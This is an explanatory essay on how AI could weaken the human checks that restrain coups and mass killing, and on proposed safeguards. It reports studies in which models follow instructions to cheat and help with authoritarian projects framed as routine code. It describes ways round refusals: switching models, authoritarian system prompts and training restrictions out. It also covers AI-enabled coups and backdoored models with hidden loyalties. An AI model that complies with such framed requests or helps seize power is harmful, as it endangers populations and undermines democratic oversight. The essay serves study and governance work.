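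How much these checks weaken would depend largely on how evenly people share the best AI systems. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a small group would find it hard to seize a country if everyone had equally capable AI. They expect access to narrow, because development costs are rising and companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. A head of state or chief executive could also demand a version without the usual safeguards.

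Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raised a related objection, that robots can't make people accept a government. One argued that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner was willing to kill or expel everyone who lived there. This is reassuring about conquest but much less so about mass killing, because a ruler who could run the mines without local workers might find it easier to kill or expel the population than to win it over.

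### How soon, and how likely?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, however quickly the models improve. Organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity, and they move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Armies and police forces also have plenty of old equipment and many people who would lose their jobs to AI, which could slow adoption.

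*My AI Opinions* replies that AI could speed up its own adoption. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire specialists to install and run them, but an advanced AI system could install and run itself. The essay still calls regulation a very strong reason to expect delay.

Regulation may not restrain a ruler, who may be able to waive the rules in an emergency. A coup also does not require a fully automated army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening. Slow adoption would give legislatures and courts time to decide whom the machines should obey, though they might not use it. Slow adoption could also lead people to give up their influence in steps too small to provoke much resistance.

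Davidson has given one of the few published estimates of the risk. He told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, another interview with him, gives his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years.

He reasoned that a coup by a company would require at least two uncertain steps. An executive would have to attempt something outrageous, and the technology would have to work. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16%, which he treated as roughly the same as 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a head of state could also attempt a coup. He considers the risk much greater in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader already controls most institutions.

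None of these figures is the probability of a mass killing, because some AI-enabled coups might not lead to one, and a government could use AI to kill people without a coup.

### Would a secure ruler have less reason to kill?

Rulers often kill out of fear. Van der Maat linked mass killing outside guerrilla areas to rivalry within the regime. A ruler whose machines protected him from coups and revolts would have less to fear. With better information, he could also arrest a few opponents instead of terrorising a whole region.

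If AI removed the existing checks on massacres, the number of massacres would rise unless greater security took away the motive of at least as many rulers as the checks now stop. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 rulers would carry out a massacre if nothing stood in their way. If checks now stop or deter 20 of them, leaving 80 massacres, security would have to take away the motive of 20 rulers to keep the number from rising. If checks now stop 80, leaving 20 massacres, it would have to take away the motive of 80. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

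Fear is also only one motive for mass killing. Hitler had no serious rival in Germany when the mass shootings of Jews began in 1941. A more secure hold on power would not have changed his beliefs about Jews, and it might have let him ignore the protests over T4.

A ruler who was replacing his soldiers and officials with machines would also be insecure until he finished, because they could still remove him and would have good reason to act before then. Van der Maat's findings suggest that mass killing away from guerrilla areas is most likely to begin during such a period of insecurity.

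## Could AI systems refuse, or new rules replace the lost checks?

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes the chance of refusal only if the AI systems do whatever the ruler tells them. Developers already train their models to decline some requests, so an automated police force might in principle refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Instructions to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions. In one task, someone sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning from one US cent for each reported 1 up to six cents for each reported 6. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for an agent to do the reporting, then gave those instructions to language models and to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to follow them. A second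 task involved declaring income subject to a 35% tax for the Red Cross.

Across the two tasks, people followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The models followed about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax task. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98%, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%.

Köbis and colleagues then added warnings. The most effective was a statement at the end of the user's instructions that the model was not permitted to misreport under any circumstances. In the die task, it cut the odds of compliance by more than 99%, which would lower a rate of 95% to about 13%. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to restrain a ruler, because the best safeguard had to name the specific misdeed and be placed in the user's instructions, which the ruler would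 control.

The comparison between people and machines may not hold for violence. Most people in the experiment refused to cheat for a few cents, but most of the policemen assigned to the firing squads at Józefów kept shooting. Developers also train models more heavily against helping with violence than against lying about dice. The models in the study are now several generations old.

Another experiment in the study is more clearly relevant to how rulers give orders. Köbis and colleagues varied how people told a simple program what to report.

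| How the die rolls were reported | People who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The person reported them | 95% |
| The person wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| The person picked example data to train the program | about 50% |
| The person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People asked for far more cheating when they didn't have to request it explicitly. A minister who would hesitate to write "kill the prisoners" might find it easier to tell an AI system to minimise the security risk in a district. Human subordinates can also act on hints, but some will ask what the minister means.

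Copies of a single AI model are also more likely than people to all respond the same way. At Józefów, the men who dropped out saved few lives because others took their places. If one copy of a model reliably refused, the rest would probably refuse too, and the ruler would have to find a different model. But a prompt that got around one copy's training would probably work on all of them.

### Requests for help with taking power

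*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with 576 requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. None of the requests named a method, so any model that refused could not have been objecting to the method.

| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
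| User takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| User takes power from one person | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models therefore helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Some of the requests involved fiction or business, and taking power can be legitimate, so helping was not necessarily a failure. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. Individual models refused between about 1% and 35% of all requests, so a ruler could get much more help by switching models.

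When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. A ruler who governed through a chain of AI systems might therefore meet more refusals, unless he told those systems to pose as people.

*The Dictatorship Eval*, a March 2026 test by the political scientist Hall, used requests closer to a ruler's actual orders. It gave five models 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods, such as building a mass surveillance system. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

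All five models complied almost every time when Hall presented the same kind of work as routine programming, even though the surrounding code made its purpose obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company. Refusals were rare, but Claude declined to improve code for identifying dissidents and targeting them for disruption. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked the scores against human ratings, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

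The pattern resembles Milgram's finding that volunteers rarely refused when they only did supporting tasks. Much of what officials do in a mass killing is supporting work. A model that would refuse to plan a massacre might still remove duplicate names from a list of people to deport.

A government that runs a model can also write the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each conversation. *AuAu* (2026) reports that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly increased authoritarian tendencies in 15 of 17 models. Newer models do not always refuse more than older ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions on topics such as radicalisation, but that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request.

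Refusals can even help a ruler. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese models refused far more often when the request concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse help with organising people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors worried more about collective action than about criticism.

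People who resist a ruler often have to break his rules, as Dutch people did when they hid Jews from the Germans. Models are reluctant to help with that too. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models from seven families declined 75% of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules.

### Would armed machines commit fewer atrocities?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that armed robots could behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can wait until it is sure that a person is armed. It won't take revenge for a dead friend, and it could record crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and about 10% reported mistreating them. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that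 would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that violated them.

Human Rights Watch disagreed in *Losing Humanity* (2012), arguing that soldiers feel compassion, which restrains them from killing, as well as the fear and anger that drive them to it. It warned that a dictator with fully autonomous weapons would no longer have to fear that his troops might refuse to fire on their own people. Its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, extended the case against these weapons to policing, including the policing of protests.

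Arkin is mainly concerned with crimes that soldiers commit without orders, while the dictator in Human Rights Watch's example has ordered the killing. Chae finds that weak armies in democracies may kill more civilians, partly because commanders can't control their troops, which suggests that disciplined machines could save some lives. But the men of Battalion 101 shot the Jews of Józefów because they were following orders, not out of fear or revenge, and so did most of the killers in the largest massacres. An ethical governor would have stopped machines given the same orders only if the government had been unable to switch it off.

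### Refusal and human control

An AI system that can refuse a ruler's orders can also refuse justified ones. Anthropic's alignment researchers distinguish harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. Efforts to prevent one could make the other more likely. For example, a military AI system that refuses orders that look like part of a coup might also refuse to help stop a coup if the plotters had fed it false reports.

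Developers have struck this balance differently. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. It also tells Claude not to use deception or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

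These positions are closer than they appear, because a model can decline an order and still let people turn it off. A soldier who puts down his rifle is much less of a threat to his officers than one who points it at them. But a ruler can turn off a model that refuses and install one that doesn't. Putting human control first also leaves open which humans should have control, which is the main question when a president is trying to take over a country.

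Training may not produce reliable refusals. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hall's results seem to be an example, because models that refused a request in conversation went along with the same aim in code.

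Hall also gives reasons against having models refuse. The same request to streamline content moderation could come from an honest agency or a repressive one, and the model often can't tell which. If developers decide what their models will do for governments, private companies may overrule elected officials.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 this disagreement became a legal dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department in January to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three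 days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Besides ending a contract, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

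Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it under two laws. The California court called the government's record "slim", and in August it found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

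On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

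In this case the company refused, rather than the model. Anthropic lost its military contracts as a result, and the Pentagon still looked for other suppliers. The refusal did cause some delay. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that it could not replace the model immediately.

Anthropic also had protections that a company in a dictatorship would lack. It could sue, and one court ruled in its favour. Retired military officers filed briefs in its support, as did employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

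Hall quotes Hegseth's objection that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In Tsebelis's terms, Hegseth was accusing the company of making itself a veto player. Nobody elected Anthropic, and like any veto player, it would block only what it objected to. Its terms banned mass surveillance of Americans but not of foreigners, and most of the people democracies have killed were foreigners or others who could not vote.

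### Replacing the old checks with rules

Most of the proposed safeguards imitate checks that used to depend on people, and each could fail in much the same way as the check it imitates.

| Proposal | Check it imitates | How a ruler could get round it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that follow the law | Officials and soldiers who refuse illegal orders | Change the law, or decide what it means | Independent courts interpret the law, and no one person can retrain the systems |
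| Several independent suppliers | Divided armed forces | Use only the most obedient supplier | Operations need systems from more than one supplier |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Legislatures that scrutinise the army | Demand open loyalty instead | Auditors answer to the legislature and can block a system |
| Human approval for force | Soldiers who decline to shoot | Appoint loyal approvers | Several people must agree, and the ruler doesn't choose them |
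| Whistleblower and disclosure laws | Insiders who talk to the press | Keep the number of insiders small | Someone outside the government holds copies of the records |

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and think these would be especially dangerous if governments used them.

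The T4 killings show how such a rule might have helped. Hitler authorised them in a private letter and never made them legal. When the judge Lothar Kreyssig learned that patients under his guardianship were being killed, he objected that the letter was not a law and accused one of the programme's leaders of murder. The government forced him to retire. An AI system that followed German law as Kreyssig did would have refused to process the patients' forms. If thousands of copies had been doing this work, removing one would not have stopped the others from refusing.

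But the Enabling Act of 1933 had allowed Hitler's government to pass laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. He could have legalised the killings by decree, and a system that only followed current law would then have helped. He chose not to, partly to keep the programme secret. A rule that AI must follow the law could therefore force a ruler to act more openly, even where it can't stop him. To do more, the systems would need to give priority to some laws that he can't change by himself, such as a constitutional ban on killing without trial.

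Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent companies and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. This might work against coups, but a government might need only one obedient supplier to carry out a massacre, just as it might need only one obedient force.

The companies may also depend on each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing AI systems helps only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering control. Suppose there are three ways to stop a rogue system. The first needs the courts and data-centre company A, the second needs army engineers and company A, and the third needs the legislature and company B. Anyone who controls both companies can block all three. If the third also needed company A, controlling that company would be enough, no matter how many firms had built the models.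 Mathematicians call a group that includes at least one participant from each method a hitting set, and the arrangement is safer when even the smallest hitting set is large.

**Audits.** Independent experts could search a model, its training data and its code for hidden loyalties. Researchers have already built models whose goals stay hidden until a particular trigger appears, so the danger isn't purely hypothetical. Forethought warns that detecting a hidden loyalty could be very difficult if the developer had much better technology than the auditors. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would also find nothing wrong with a system that openly obeyed the president, although open obedience is the greater danger for mass killing.

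**Human approval.** A rule that a person must approve each use of force means someone can still refuse, but how much it helps depends on how many people must agree. Suppose each approver independently has a 15% chance of refusing to authorise a massacre, the middle of Browning's range for Józefów.

| Approvers who must all agree | Chance that at least one refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
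| 20 | 96% |

A similar rate of refusal made little difference at Józefów, but a unanimity rule would let a small minority stop the killing. A ruler would try to pick 20 loyalists, so it would help to draw the approvers by lot from a large pool of officers and judges. Approvers who watched each other would not decide independently, so it would also help to have them vote in secret. They would also need enough time and information to judge each case, which the Israeli officer who described using Lavender seems not to have had. An army could not fight a war this way, so the rule would suit the use of force at home better than combat abroad.

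**Disclosure.** Laws that protect whistleblowers do little if hardly anyone knows about the killing. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An AI system can record every order it receives, while a human subordinate may have only the memory of a conversation. A ruler would erase the records if he could, so a court or legislature would need to receive copies automatically, and someone would have to read them in time to act.

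**Vetoes over military use.** *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving committees a legally protected veto over the transfer of AI research to the military. The committees would include seats for the communities most at risk, whom the usual holders of vetoes tend to ignore. In the paper's simple model, responsibility weakens as more organisations are involved, and with six in the chain, only about 13% of it remains enforceable. Adding a veto raises this to 100%, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile groups could take over the committees.

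Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but it expects some, such as technically enforced terms of service, to survive because he could not remove them alone. How well these terms would hold depends partly on where the restriction is. Liu and colleagues explain that a filter on a company's servers covers only that company's service, while a restriction trained into a model is copied along with the model. A government with its own copy can try to train the restriction out, and one that builds its own models doesn't need to accept a supplier's terms.
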